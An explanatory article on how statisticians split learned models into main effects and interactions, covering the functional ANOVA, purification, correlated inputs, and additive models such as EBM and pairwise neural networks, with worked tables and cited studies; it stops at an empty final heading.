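# Separating main effects from interactions in learned models, and checking an interaction by refitting on subgroups

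## What main effects and interactions are

A predictive model takes the values of several variables and returns a number, such as a price, a risk or an expected count of insurance claims. Statisticians describe such a model by splitting its output into terms. A main effect is the part of a prediction that depends on one variable alone. An interaction is the part that depends on two or more variables jointly and that no sum of functions of fewer variables can reproduce. Both ideas are much older than machine learning. Agricultural and medical researchers needed them to describe experiments with more than one treatment, and people now use them to study what a trained model does with its inputs.

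### A table of six predictions

Suppose a model has only two inputs: x1, which can be 1, 2 or 3, and x2, which can be 0 or 1. Its six predictions fit in a table. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) compares two versions of this table.

| | Additive: x2 = 0 | Additive: x2 = 1 | Change | Interacting: x2 = 0 | Interacting: x2 = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
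| x1 = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
| x1 = 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 70 | 130 | +60 |

The additive version needs one constant and two short lists. Each value is 100, plus 0, −10 or −30 depending on the row, plus 0 or 20 depending on the column. Raising x2 adds 20 in every row, so a reader can learn what x2 does without knowing x1.

The interacting version differs in one cell, which holds 130 instead of 90. Raising x2 now adds 20, 20 and 60, depending on the row. No constant and pair of lists can produce these numbers, because adding them always gives the same change in every row. We can test for an interaction in any four cells at the corners of a rectangle by adding the two on one diagonal and subtracting the two on the other. For the top and bottom rows, the interacting version gives 130 + 100 − 120 − 70 = 40, and the additive version gives 90 + 100 − 120 − 70 = 0.

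The same test applies to larger models. According to *Function Trees* (2024), two variables do not interact if the whole function is a sum of two functions, one that leaves out the first variable and one that leaves out the second. The condition extends to larger groups. For example, the product x1 · x2 · x3 contains a three-variable interaction because it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each use only two of the variables.

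The main effect of x2 in the interacting table depends partly on convention. One convention is to say that x2 adds 20 everywhere and that a single cell gets an extra 40. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* does this with house prices: 150,000 for a small house in a bad location, 100,000 more for a big one, 50,000 more for a good location, and a further 100,000 for a house that is both big and in a good location. Another convention is to use x2's average effect over the three rows, about 33, as its main effect and spread the remainder over all six cells by removing row and column means. The two conventions give different main effects, but both leave a nonzero interaction.

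### Curves without interactions, and interactions without curves

An additive model outputs a sum of functions of single variables, and those functions need not be straight lines. Ordinary regression multiplies each variable by a fixed coefficient. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) replaces each of those products with a smooth curve estimated from the data. The additive table above is nonlinear in x1, because moving x1 from 1 to 2 changes the prediction by 10 and moving it from 2 to 3 changes it by 20. In the product x1 · x2, the prediction is a straight line in either variable while the other stays fixed, but the variables interact because the slope of x2 is x1. A model can therefore have either nonlinearity or interaction without the other.

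Main effects and interactions are easy to confuse in data. In the additive table, if one group of people is all in row 1 and another is all in row 2, one more step of x1 lowers the output by 10 points for the first group and 20 for the second, although the same curve governs both. Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, simulates a realistic version. Extreme temperatures damage health along the same curve for rich and poor, but poorer people have more exposure and so are on a steeper part of it. A little more heat therefore harms them more on average.

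Psychologists and political scientists disagree about whether to call that an interaction. Psychologists compare groups at equal exposure, while political scientists compare them at their actual exposure. Serrano-Serrat accepts both quantities as legitimate and shows that they differ only when the effect is nonlinear and the groups also differ in exposure. A planner who expects temperatures to rise for everyone needs the comparison at actual exposure. Someone who suspects that richer people shelter better needs the comparison at equal exposure, and only a difference there is an interaction in the sense of the table. According to *Interacting With Curves*, the usual regression with a product term, which assumes straight lines, can detect a nonexistent interaction every time in realistic situations.

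### The scale on which the terms add

The scale on which a model adds its terms is called its link scale, and in many models it differs from the scale of the final predictions. A probability p has to stay between 0 and 1, so Hastie and Tibshirani's version for yes-or-no outcomes adds its curves on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then converts the total to a probability.

The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose two risk factors each triple the odds of a disease, and the starting risk is 10%. Either factor alone raises the risk to 25%, and both together raise it to 50%. The effects add exactly on the log-odds scale, so there is no interaction there. They do interact on the probability scale, where each factor adds 15 percentage points on its own and 25 when the other is already present.

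The direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) gives lung cancer figures in which asbestos exposure raises the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% among smokers. The increase in percentage points is much larger for smokers, but the ratio is smaller, at 4.7 against 6.1 for non-smokers. The tutorial also notes that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the difference and ratio scales. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of an interaction that doesn't name the scale. For a practical choice, such as whose homes to clear of asbestos first, the difference in percentage points is the relevant measure because it shows how many cases would be prevented.

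Some interactions remain on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive, and point out that no transformation can do so when an effect reverses direction. The interaction in the interacting table is therefore not removable. Moving x1 from 1 to 3 lowers the prediction by 30 when x2 is 0 and raises it by 10 when x2 is 1, and these changes keep their opposite directions under any rescaling that preserves the order of the numbers.

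### Moderators and subgroups

An interaction between two variables has no direction, but people usually ask about it in one direction, such as whether the effect of a treatment depends on some characteristic. The moderator is the variable they think changes the effect of the other, and a subgroup is a part of the data defined by the moderator's values, such as all the women or everyone over sixty. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of coffee and Parkinson's disease, with sex as the moderator. Men who drank six or more cups a week had about a third of the risk of men who drank none (a relative risk of 0.34), while among women the relative risk was 1.09, which is no evidence of any effect. The same arithmetic could show how coffee changes the effect of being male, but that question makes little biological sense.

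A common check for interactions, the subgroup refit, treats x1 as the moderator. The analyst splits the data into three parts by x1, fits the same simple model of x2 to each part, and compares the fitted effects. These would be about 20 in all three parts if the data follow the additive table, and about 20, 20 and 60 if they follow the interacting table.

### Why people want the split

The simplest reason to separate main effects from interactions is to make a model readable. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes an additive model with some pairwise terms, which are functions of two variables. Every function in the model works as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the software looks up one entry per term, adds the entries and converts the total from the link scale. A person can plot every term and see what it contributes.

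Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are black-box models, which people study through their predictions because the internal form is not directly readable. If the interactions in such a model are weak, a few one-variable curves describe it well. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) relies on this for a neural network that models how much sunlight snow reflects. For each of the six pairs of inputs, it reports a statistic whose square is roughly the non-additive share of the pair's joint effect. The largest value is 0.18, or about 3% when squared, so the paper summarizes the network by its single-variable effects.

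*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) cites an additive model of hospital records in which asthma was associated with a *lower* likelihood of dying from pneumonia. An auditor who sees that term can question it before anyone uses the model to decide which patients may go home. But the term shows the full effect of asthma in the model only if asthma appears in no interaction. An interaction with age, for example, could weaken or reverse the effect for some patients.

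The remaining reason to identify interactions is to add them to a simpler model. Insurers often set prices with an additive tariff. In French motor insurance data, Gao and Sun found that new cars of one brand had 0.45 claims per policy-year, against 0.08 for older cars of that brand and 0.10 to 0.19 for new cars of other brands. Separate price adjustments for newness and brand cannot capture this without overcharging somebody. An insurer can use a flexible model to find the pair and then add it to the tariff as one explicit term. Gao and Sun's method kept 12 of the 36 possible pairs on average, and those 12 gave an additive model 90% of the improvement from all 36. *Reluctant Interaction Inference after Additive Modeling* (2025) warns that spurious interactions make a model both less accurate and harder to interpret, and advises analysts to stay with an additive model unless the evidence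 clearly warrants more.

### Three questions to keep apart

"Is there an interaction between x1 and x2?" can mean three things.

One question is whether the model contains the interaction. This is a question about a function, so anyone who can get predictions from the model can investigate it. The model nearly always contains the interaction to some degree, because a flexible model also fits the noise in its training data.

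Checking an interaction can mean testing whether the data support it. Gao and Sun do this by training two models on separate parts of the data and comparing the patterns. In one split of the French data, vehicle age and region formed the fifth strongest pair in one model, but the other model reproduced only 3% of the pattern. Each model had fitted its own regional corrections for new cars, in some regions from only several hundred cars. For vehicle age and brand, the strongest pair, 78% of the pattern was reproduced.

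An interaction can also mean that one variable changes the effect of another in the world. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, gives an example where this meaning leads to a different answer from the other two. In a randomized trial of a drug for high blood pressure, a person's genotype determines how well the drug works and also influences hair colour. The drug's effect therefore differs between people with dark and fair hair. A flexible model trained on drug and hair colour would contain the interaction, and a new trial in the same population would confirm it. Dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect, though a doctor could still use hair colour as a rough guide to who will benefit.

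Conversely, a comparison of subgroups can hide an interaction. In another of VanderWeele's examples, a weight-loss drug and exercise reinforce each other in children, but the children who exercise more also eat more sugar, which can offset the boost that exercise gives the drug. VanderWeele acknowledges that exact cancellation is unlikely, but a strong interaction may still leave only a faint difference between the subgroups.

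Published research often blurs these meanings. The review *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* examined 107 studies of whether the effect of pollution differs between racial and ethnic groups, and found that 23 described their analysis only in terms such as "interaction" or "stratification". The intended meaning affects what a researcher should adjust for. Someone who wants to know what would happen if both variables changed must adjust for anything else that influences both the moderator and the outcome. Someone who only wants to know whether the effect differs between existing groups should not adjust for those influences, because they are part of the difference.

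## Making the split unique: functional ANOVA and purification

A model's predictions do not determine its main effects. We can subtract a quantity from an interaction term and add it to a main effect without changing any prediction. Two analysts can therefore split the same model into different terms and draw opposite conclusions. Statisticians prevent this by imposing conditions that only one split satisfies.

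### One function, several descriptions

For two yes-or-no variables x1 and x2, coded as 0 and 1, AND(x1, x2) equals 1 when both are 1, and OR(x1, x2) equals 1 when at least one is. Because OR(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − AND(x1, x2), a model that outputs OR has at least two correct descriptions. One has an OR interaction and no main effects. The other has two main effects of 1 each and a negative AND interaction, which keeps the total from reaching 2. A reader given the first description would conclude that neither variable has any effect by itself, while a reader given the second would conclude that each has a full effect.

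Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by centring the variables, so that each takes the values −0.5 and 0.5. Let XOR(x1, x2) be +1 when the two variables differ and −1 when they are equal. Then:

AND(x1, x2) = 0.25 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25 XOR(x1, x2)

OR(x1, x2) = 0.75 + 0.5(x1 − 0.5) + 0.5(x2 − 0.5) + 0.25 XOR(x1, x2)

The main effects of AND and OR now match. Their interactions have the same size but opposite signs, although Lengerich and colleagues call them identical. The AND interaction adds 0.25 when the two variables agree and subtracts 0.25 when they differ, and the OR interaction does the reverse.

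The same problem affects a very common interaction model in statistics, a + bX1 + cX2 + dX1X2. The data determine its four coefficients, so it looks safe. But for any constants α and β, this expression makes exactly the same predictions:

(a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)X1 + (c + dα)X2 + d(X1 − α)(X2 − β)

The coefficient of X1 has changed from b to b + dβ, which is the slope of X1 when X2 = β. If X2 is a calendar year, for instance, b is the slope of X1 in the year 0, and counting years from 2000 gives a different "main effect" for the same model. The difference can be as large as we like. Suppose a = 0, b = c = d = 1, and X1 and X2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With α = β = 0, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the predictions. With α = β = −1, the same function is written as (X1 + 1)(X2 + 1) − 1, which has no main effects, so the interaction accounts for all of the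 variance.

Subtracting each variable's mean before multiplying works if the variables are uncorrelated. If their correlation is ρ, the product term averages ρ instead of zero. Lengerich and colleagues point out that choosing α and β so that αβ = −ρ restores a zero average, but infinitely many pairs do that, and they imply very different main effects. Requiring a zero overall average is therefore not enough to make the split unique.

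### The functional ANOVA conditions

ANOVA stands for analysis of variance. The functional ANOVA writes a function F of several variables as

F(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + …

with a constant, one term for each variable, one for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the variables together. To make the terms unique, it requires many averages to be zero. Choose any term and any one of its variables, hold the term's other variables fixed, and average over the chosen one. The result must be zero. A main effect must therefore average zero over its variable, and a pair term, laid out as a table, must average zero along every row and down every column. For a pair term this means

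Σj w(i, j) f12(i, j) = 0 for every row i, and Σi w(i, j) f12(i, j) = 0 for every column j.

The weight function w sets how much each combination of values counts. Analysts usually want w to be the share of the population with that combination. The main effects and interactions then depend on both the model and the population, so the same model can have different main effects in two hospitals with different patients.

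With two variables, the conditions hold exactly when the pair term is uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone. The main effects then explain as much of the model's output as they can, and the pair term has the lowest variance of any interaction that reproduces the model. Whether there is an interaction still depends on the scale of the output. For example, the product of two positive variables contains an interaction, but taking the logarithm removes it.

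When the variables are independent, the terms have explicit formulas, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. The constant f0 is the average of F. The main effect f1(x1) is the average of F among cases with that value of x1, minus f0, and f2 has the same form. The interaction f12 is F minus f0, f1 and f2.

### Centring a table by hand

The interacting table from the previous section has the rows (100, 120), (90, 110) and (70, 130). With equal weights, the average of all six cells is 103.33. The row averages are 110, 100 and 100, and the column averages are 86.67 and 120. Subtracting 103.33 from these averages gives the main effects, and what remains in each cell is the interaction:

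| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | Main effect of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 6.67 | −6.67 | 6.67 |
| x1 = 2 | 6.67 | −6.67 | −3.33 |
| x1 = 3 | −13.33 | 13.33 | −3.33 |
| Main effect of x2 | −16.67 | 16.67 | |

The bottom right prediction, for example, is 103.33 − 3.33 + 16.67 + 13.33 = 130.

We made this table by adding 40 to one cell of an additive table, but the interaction now appears in all six cells, and only a third of the 40 remains in the original cell. In general, if the variables are independent, the fraction that remains is (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the weight of the cell's row and q the weight of its column. Here that is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. In a ten-by-ten table with equal weights, 81% would remain, so a local interaction is easier to recognise in a finer table.

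The extra 40 also changed the main effects. In the additive table, moving x1 from 2 to 3 lowered every prediction by 20. The main effect of x1 is now the same at 2 and 3, because the move lowers the prediction by 20 when x2 is 0 and raises it by 20 when x2 is 1. A plot of this main effect would be flat between 2 and 3, although the prediction changes at both values of x2.

Changing the weights changes the split, even though the six predictions stay the same. Suppose only 10% of cases have x1 = 3 and the other two rows share the rest equally. The average effect of raising x2 then falls from 33.33 to 24, and the interaction in the bottom right cell grows from 13.33 to 18.

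### Purification, step by step

Decision trees cut each variable into intervals and predict a constant within each resulting box. A model made of such trees, each using at most two variables, is therefore a collection of tables. Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm moves numbers between these tables until they satisfy the functional ANOVA conditions. For a pair of variables it works like this:

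1. Compute the weighted mean of each row of the interaction table. Subtract it from every cell in that row, and add it to the matching entry in the main effect of the row variable.
2. Do the same for the columns and the column variable.
3. Check the rows again, because step 2 may have disturbed them. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until every row and column has a mean of zero.
4. Subtract the weighted mean of each main effect from that main effect, and add it to the constant.

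The algorithm starts with the interactions that involve the most variables. It moves what it can from three-variable tables into two-variable tables, from those into main effects, and from main effects into the constant. Whatever it subtracts from one term it adds to another, so the predictions never change.

A model could store all six predictions of the interacting table in one interaction term. In that case, step 1 moves 110, 100 and 100 into the main effect of x1 and leaves the rows (−10, 10), (−10, 10) and (−30, 30). Step 2 moves −16.67 and 16.67 into the main effect of x2 and leaves the interaction shown above. Each row still has a mean of zero, so neither step needs repeating, and step 4 moves 103.33 into the constant.

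One round is enough if the two variables are independent under the weights. Otherwise, Lengerich and colleagues state that each round at least halves the remaining imbalance, but this bound fails when the variables are strongly correlated. Suppose two yes-or-no variables have 45% of the weight on each of the two cells where they agree and 5% on each of the other two. Each round of rows and columns then leaves 64% of the imbalance, so reducing it a hundredfold takes eleven rounds instead of the seven needed with halving. The algorithm still converges quickly enough for practical use. In the paper's simulations with random tables and random weights, the first round moved almost everything.

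The harder problem is choosing the weights. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the data the correct choice, but it is rarely known, so they try three substitutes: equal weights for all cells, each cell's observed share of the training data, and a mixture of the two. InterpretML's *purify* function leaves the choice to the user, who supplies a table of weights along with the table of effects.

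### What purification changed in real models

Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to two kinds of tree-based additive models with pairwise terms. One was XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, restricted to trees that combine at most two variables. Its training does not favour main effects over interactions. The other was GA2M, which fits the main effects first, so the algorithm should have less to move from the interactions into the main effects.

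One data set concerned COMPAS, a commercial system whose scores guide bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica released COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with records of who reoffended. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to predict the scores and the reoffending. Many main effects read directly from XGBoost had the opposite sign to those in the other additive models. After purification, the XGBoost model with pairwise terms agreed with the others much better. An auditor who looked only at the unpurified terms could have reported that a characteristic raises the predicted risk when it lowers that risk on average. The choice of weights also changed the strength of the effects considerably. The paper says in one place that this choice occasionally changed their signs and in another that it did not.

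The second data set contains house prices in California districts from the 1990 census. In the unpurified model, the interaction between latitude and longitude had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. A table of latitudes and longitudes has to include such places, because the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco meet in the sea. After purification, the high values in the ocean disappeared from the interaction. Lengerich and colleagues attribute those values to the influence of the two metropolitan areas. The model still makes the same prediction for that point in the ocean. Purification only changed how the prediction is divided among the terms, using weights that give little importance to places where nobody lives.

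The third was MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records, where the task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Purification barely changed GA2M's curve for age but noticeably changed XGBoost's. Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure of kidney function, is involved in many interactions, and its curve changed a lot even in GA2M. Different weights also gave different curves, especially around a value of 50. Doctors looking for a risk threshold in such a curve would need to know which weights the analyst had used.

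Some of the purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Since purification adds nothing to a model, the jaggedness must already have been in the interaction terms, where it is harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues infer that tree-based models estimate interactions noisily, and suggest that smoothing the interactions might improve accuracy, though they report only preliminary results.

### Rereading a study of gene interactions

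Centring can also change how we interpret experiments on finding interactions. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), in *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can find pairs of interacting genetic variants. Each simulated data set had 1,000 people and 100 variants. Two of the variants could interact, five had only separate effects, and 93 had no effect. The researchers varied how the two variants that could interact affected the log-odds of disease, then checked how highly three measures of joint importance ranked the pair.

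For random forests, the measures seldom ranked the interacting pair first. With moderate effects, they even ranked the pair higher when it had two main effects and no interaction than when it had only an interaction.

Lengerich and colleagues observe that "interaction only" is a misleading name for a product x1 · x2 with no separate x1 or x2 terms, because a product of uncentred variables has main effects once we centre it. Their calculation assumes variants coded as 0 or 1 with equal weights. The actual simulation used counts of zero, one or two copies of each variant, with a frequency of 0.2 or 0.4, so the average number of copies is 0.4 or 0.8. The last two columns of this table use these averages. All values are multiples of the simulation's effect size.

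| Relationship | Original coefficients (variant 1, variant 2, product) | Main effects, equal 0/1 weights | Main effects, frequency 0.2 | Main effects, frequency 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Modifier | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.4, 1.4 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| No interaction | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Redundant | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2 |
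| Synergistic | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.4, 1.4 | 1.8, 1.8 |

The four relationships with an interaction differ in their main effects, but their interactions are the same size, though negative in the redundant case. Lengerich and colleagues draw the more optimistic conclusion from this that, among equally strong interactions, random forests more readily find those between variables with strong main effects.

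The corrected columns support them. When Wright and colleagues raised the frequency of the interacting variants from 0.2 to 0.4, detection improved for every relationship except the redundant one, whose main effects shrink to a third. It improved most for "interaction only", whose main effects double.

But the original warning still holds, because the importance measures ranked the "no interaction" pair, which has no interaction under any weights, above a pair that had one. A high rank could therefore come from main effects alone. Wright and colleagues say that random forests "capture" interactions, in that the trees use them, but that these measures do not "detect" them as interactions.

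### What breaks when inputs are correlated

Hoeffding's formulas assume independent variables, but real inputs rarely are independent. For example, suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, where x1 and x2 are the earlier yes-or-no variables that agree in 90% of cases. Its average prediction is 0.9 among cases with x2 = 1 and 0.1 among cases with x2 = 0. Hoeffding's formula therefore gives x2 a main effect of 0.8 and an interaction that cancels it, both of which are artefacts of the correlation. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that the formula gives the correct split for every function only if the inputs are mutually independent.

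Treating the inputs as independent has a different drawback. It gives weight to combinations that hardly ever occur, where a model has had little training data and may predict badly. For this reason, Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA in 2007, building on work by Charles Stone. It keeps the zero-average conditions but takes the weights from the joint distribution of the inputs. An interaction must still be uncorrelated with the main effects of its own variables, but the main effects of different variables may now be correlated with each other. Purification computes this version if the user supplies joint weights.

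Under the 90% weights, the interaction in AND(x1, x2) is 0.05 in the two cells where the variables agree and −0.45 in the two where they differ. It accounts for 9% of the variance in the output, compared with 33% under equal weights. The share is smaller because x2 is now usually 1 when x1 is 1, so x1 alone predicts AND well.

Correlation can also produce main effects with unexpected shapes. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works this out for the product X1 · X2 of two normally distributed variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each variable gets the main effect

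ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x² − 1),

which is zero without correlation and 0.4(x² − 1) when ρ is 0.5. The U shape arises because X2 tends to be close to X1, so the product resembles X1 squared. It is a correct summary of how the predictions vary with X1 in that population. But nobody should take it as evidence that the model contains a squared term.

The variances of the terms also no longer add up to the variance of the predictions. In the AND example, each main effect has a variance of 0.0625 and the interaction has 0.0225, for a total of 0.1475, but the variance of the output is 0.2475. The remaining 0.10 comes from the covariance between the two main effects, and we cannot attribute it to either variable alone. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore report both the variance of each term and its covariance with other terms.

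They also show that a unique split exists under two conditions. No group of inputs may exactly determine another group that it does not contain, and the dependence between groups must stay below a limit, which they express through a matrix of generalized correlations. These conditions are much weaker than independence, but they gave no practical way to estimate the terms from data.

### Estimating the terms from a sample

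Bénard provides one, the TreeHFD algorithm, for boosted trees and random forests. It takes each tree separately and uses the tree's split points to divide the inputs into boxes. Each term of the decomposition has one unknown number per box. A least-squares fit chooses these numbers so that the terms add up to the tree's predictions and each term's average over the data is as close to zero as possible. Summing each term over the trees gives the terms of the whole model. A single shallow tree uses few variables, so the method never has to estimate the joint distribution of all the inputs.

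On nine public data sets, the main effects and pairwise terms explained all but 0.1% to 3% of the variance in the models' predictions. Bénard also compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the variables. For the seven data sets with figures for both methods, the largest correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects was at most 0.07 with TreeHFD and between 0.13 and 0.85 with TreeSHAP. For one model of the California housing data, the interaction of latitude and longitude accounted for 4% of the variance with TreeHFD and 16% with TreeSHAP. However, TreeHFD needs access to the inside of the trees, is slow for deep trees, and reproduces any overfitting in the model.

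*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the numerical search with explicit formulas for inputs that take a limited number of values. It builds each term from patterns of plus and minus signs, divided by the probability of each combination of values. For two yes-or-no variables, the interaction must be proportional to +1/probability where the variables agree and −1/probability where they differ. If each agreeing combination has probability 0.45 and each differing one has probability 0.05, the second number is nine times the first in magnitude, as in the AND example. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the amount of each pattern in the model. The exact solution is practical up to about 10,000 possible combinations of values.

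In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) handle continuous inputs by replacing the sign patterns with polynomials and dividing by the probability density. They prove that every function has a unique and stable expansion in these terms if the inputs lie in a bounded box and the density never falls to zero inside it. Their estimator needs only a model's predictions, so it also works for neural networks. On six data sets, they reproduced at least 85% of the variance in every tested model's predictions using main effects and pairwise terms, or main effects alone for two of the data sets. This is good evidence that the models were mostly simple, but weaker evidence that each individual curve is right, because the estimator relies on rough density estimates and the paper offers no theory of its error.

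### Combinations that never occur

Many real datasets don't meet the requirement that the density never fall to zero, because some combinations of values never occur. For example, hospital records contain no pregnant men, and housing data contain no houses in the Pacific Ocean. For such data, the split can again fail to be unique.

Ferrere and colleagues give two examples in their paper on categorical inputs. If x1 always equals x2, a model that uses x1 and a model that uses x2 make the same predictions for every case that occurs, so we cannot determine from any amount of data which variable has the main effect. If x1 and x2 are never both 1, only three of the four cells occur. A constant and two main effects can reproduce any three numbers, so an interaction is never necessary. When several versions are possible, Ferrere and colleagues choose the simplest. Their algorithm tries main effects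 before pairs and pairs before larger groups, and it skips any term that the earlier ones can reproduce on the observed data. They stress that other additive methods face the same ambiguity, because it comes from the data rather than the algorithm.

This matters most when there are many variables. One of the paper's data sets describes mushrooms by 22 characteristics and contains 8,124 of the about 10¹⁴ possible combinations. Main effects alone reproduced a classifier's predictions almost perfectly. For a model that recognises poker hands, which depend on the combination of cards, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, so the method does not make every model look additive. But the mushroom result covers only the observed mushrooms, and the classifier could still contain strong interactions that would affect its predictions for combinations outside the data.

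## Models built from one-variable and two-variable terms

Purification and TreeHFD start from a finished model. An analyst can instead fit a model that is a sum of terms from the start:

g(prediction) = constant + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fjk(xj, xk),

where g converts the prediction to the link scale. Yin Lou and colleagues published a method for fitting such models in 2013 and called them GA2Ms. The formula alone does not make the terms unique, so whether the curve for a variable contains that variable's whole main effect depends on how the software fitted the terms.

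### Fitting the terms in stages

The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a fast implementation of GA2M, according to *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced it. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, describe how it works:

1. The software fits a small decision tree that uses only the first variable, and adds a fraction of its output to the prediction. It computes the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a tree of the second variable to those. It goes through all the variables in turn and repeats the cycle many times.
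2. It ranks all the pairs with a screen called FAST. For each pair, FAST cuts both variables at one point, which creates four quadrants, and predicts the remaining residuals with one constant per quadrant. It tries a grid of cut points, keeps the best ones and records how much the error falls.
3. It fits the highest-ranked pairs to the residuals in the same cyclic way, using trees that split on one variable and then on the other.
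4. It adds up the trees for each term, which gives one curve per variable and one table per pair.

The user sets the number of pairs, which defaulted to ten when *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) appeared. That paper also notes that every variable gets a main effect, even an irrelevant one.

Four quadrants can reproduce the interaction in the first section's interacting table exactly. The table's first two rows are identical once we subtract the main effects, so we can cut x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 1. A pattern that changes sign many times is harder to find. Hu and colleagues simulated the interaction sin(πx5) · sin(πx6), which alternates between positive and negative patches like a chessboard. Each quadrant contains both kinds of patch, so its average is close to zero. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.5, EBM missed this interaction and another sine-based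 one.

### When main effects absorb an interaction

The *InterpretML* paper says that cycling through the variables reduces the problems caused by correlated inputs. Cycling keeps the model from attributing a shared effect entirely to the first variable it fits. But it cannot help after the main effects are fitted, because the later stage only adds interactions.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *pureGAM* that, under the functional ANOVA conditions, a pair term is uncorrelated with the main effects of its own two variables but may be correlated with the main effect of a third. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are each 1 or −1, x1 and x2 are independent, and x3 equals their product in 90% of cases. The outcome is exactly x1 · x2. The first stage, which fits only main effects, gives 0.8x3, because x3 alone predicts the outcome fairly well. If the second stage keeps only the pair x1 and x2, it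 fits 0.36 · x1 · x2 to the residuals. The model now has a main effect for a variable it doesn't need and an interaction about a third of the right size, and its errors amount to 23% of the outcome's variance. Fitting all the terms together would recover x1 · x2 exactly.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in a larger simulation. Ten of their 30 inputs mattered, and the outcome included the products of all 45 pairs of those ten. Random noise kept the mean squared error of any model above about 0.25. They compared EBM with their own method, GAMI-Lin-T, which alternates between fitting main effects and interactions until neither improves the model. With half a million records and uncorrelated inputs, the errors were 0.263 for EBM and 0.261 for GAMI-Lin-T. With a correlation of 0.5, EBM's error rose to 0.690 and GAMI-Lin-T's to 0.270. EBM's screen had ranked all 45 pairs at the top, so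 it did not cause the larger error.

Alternating can also recover interactions that the screen missed. In another simulation with correlated inputs, FAST overlooked two weak interactions because it ranked pairs that merely resembled the strong ones above them. GAMI-Lin-T fitted the strong interactions in its first round, so those pairs could explain little of the remaining error. It then found both missing interactions in its second round.

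### Neural networks as terms

A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each variable and adds the networks' outputs, so it has no interactions. Giving every pair of variables its own network soon takes a lot of computation, since 30 variables form 435 pairs.

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, train an ordinary black-box network, measure which groups of variables interact in it, and then train an additive network with terms for only those groups. On bike rental data, the additive network's squared error was 0.387 with one-variable terms, 0.127 with pairs and 0.125 with groups of up to three. The ordinary network's error was 0.374, so the additive network with pairs was far more accurate than the network used to select them. On intensive care records, adding pairs raised the chance that the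 model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one only from 84.8% to 85.5%.

*Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) includes every pair of variables but uses one network for all of them. The model turns each variable into a short list of numbers. The shared network takes the lists for two variables and a third list learned for that pair. A final function limits the output to between 0 and 1. It is flat at both ends with a ramp in the middle, so each term resembles a softened split in a decision tree. Entering the same variable twice gives a main effect. The model adds the weighted terms and converts the total from the link scale to a prediction.

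Richman and colleagues tested this on French motor insurance claims with nine variables, which give 45 one-variable and two-variable terms. On policies held back from training, the loss, a measure of error for claim counts, was 25.445 for a model with no variables, 23.956 for an additive model, and 23.667 for the average of ten pairwise networks. Main effects alone provided 84% of the pairwise average's improvement over the model with no variables. The best competing network could combine any number of variables but had a loss of 23.711, so groups of three or more variables brought no visible benefit.

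To rank the interactions, Richman and colleagues held the additive model fixed and added one pair at a time. The most useful pair was vehicle brand and bonus-malus level, which reflects a driver's claims history, followed by region and bonus-malus level. But after they added the first pair, the best next choice was driver age and bonus-malus level. The value of a pair depends on which others are already in the model, so an analyst should not just take the top few from a single ranking.

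### Keeping main effects out of the pair terms

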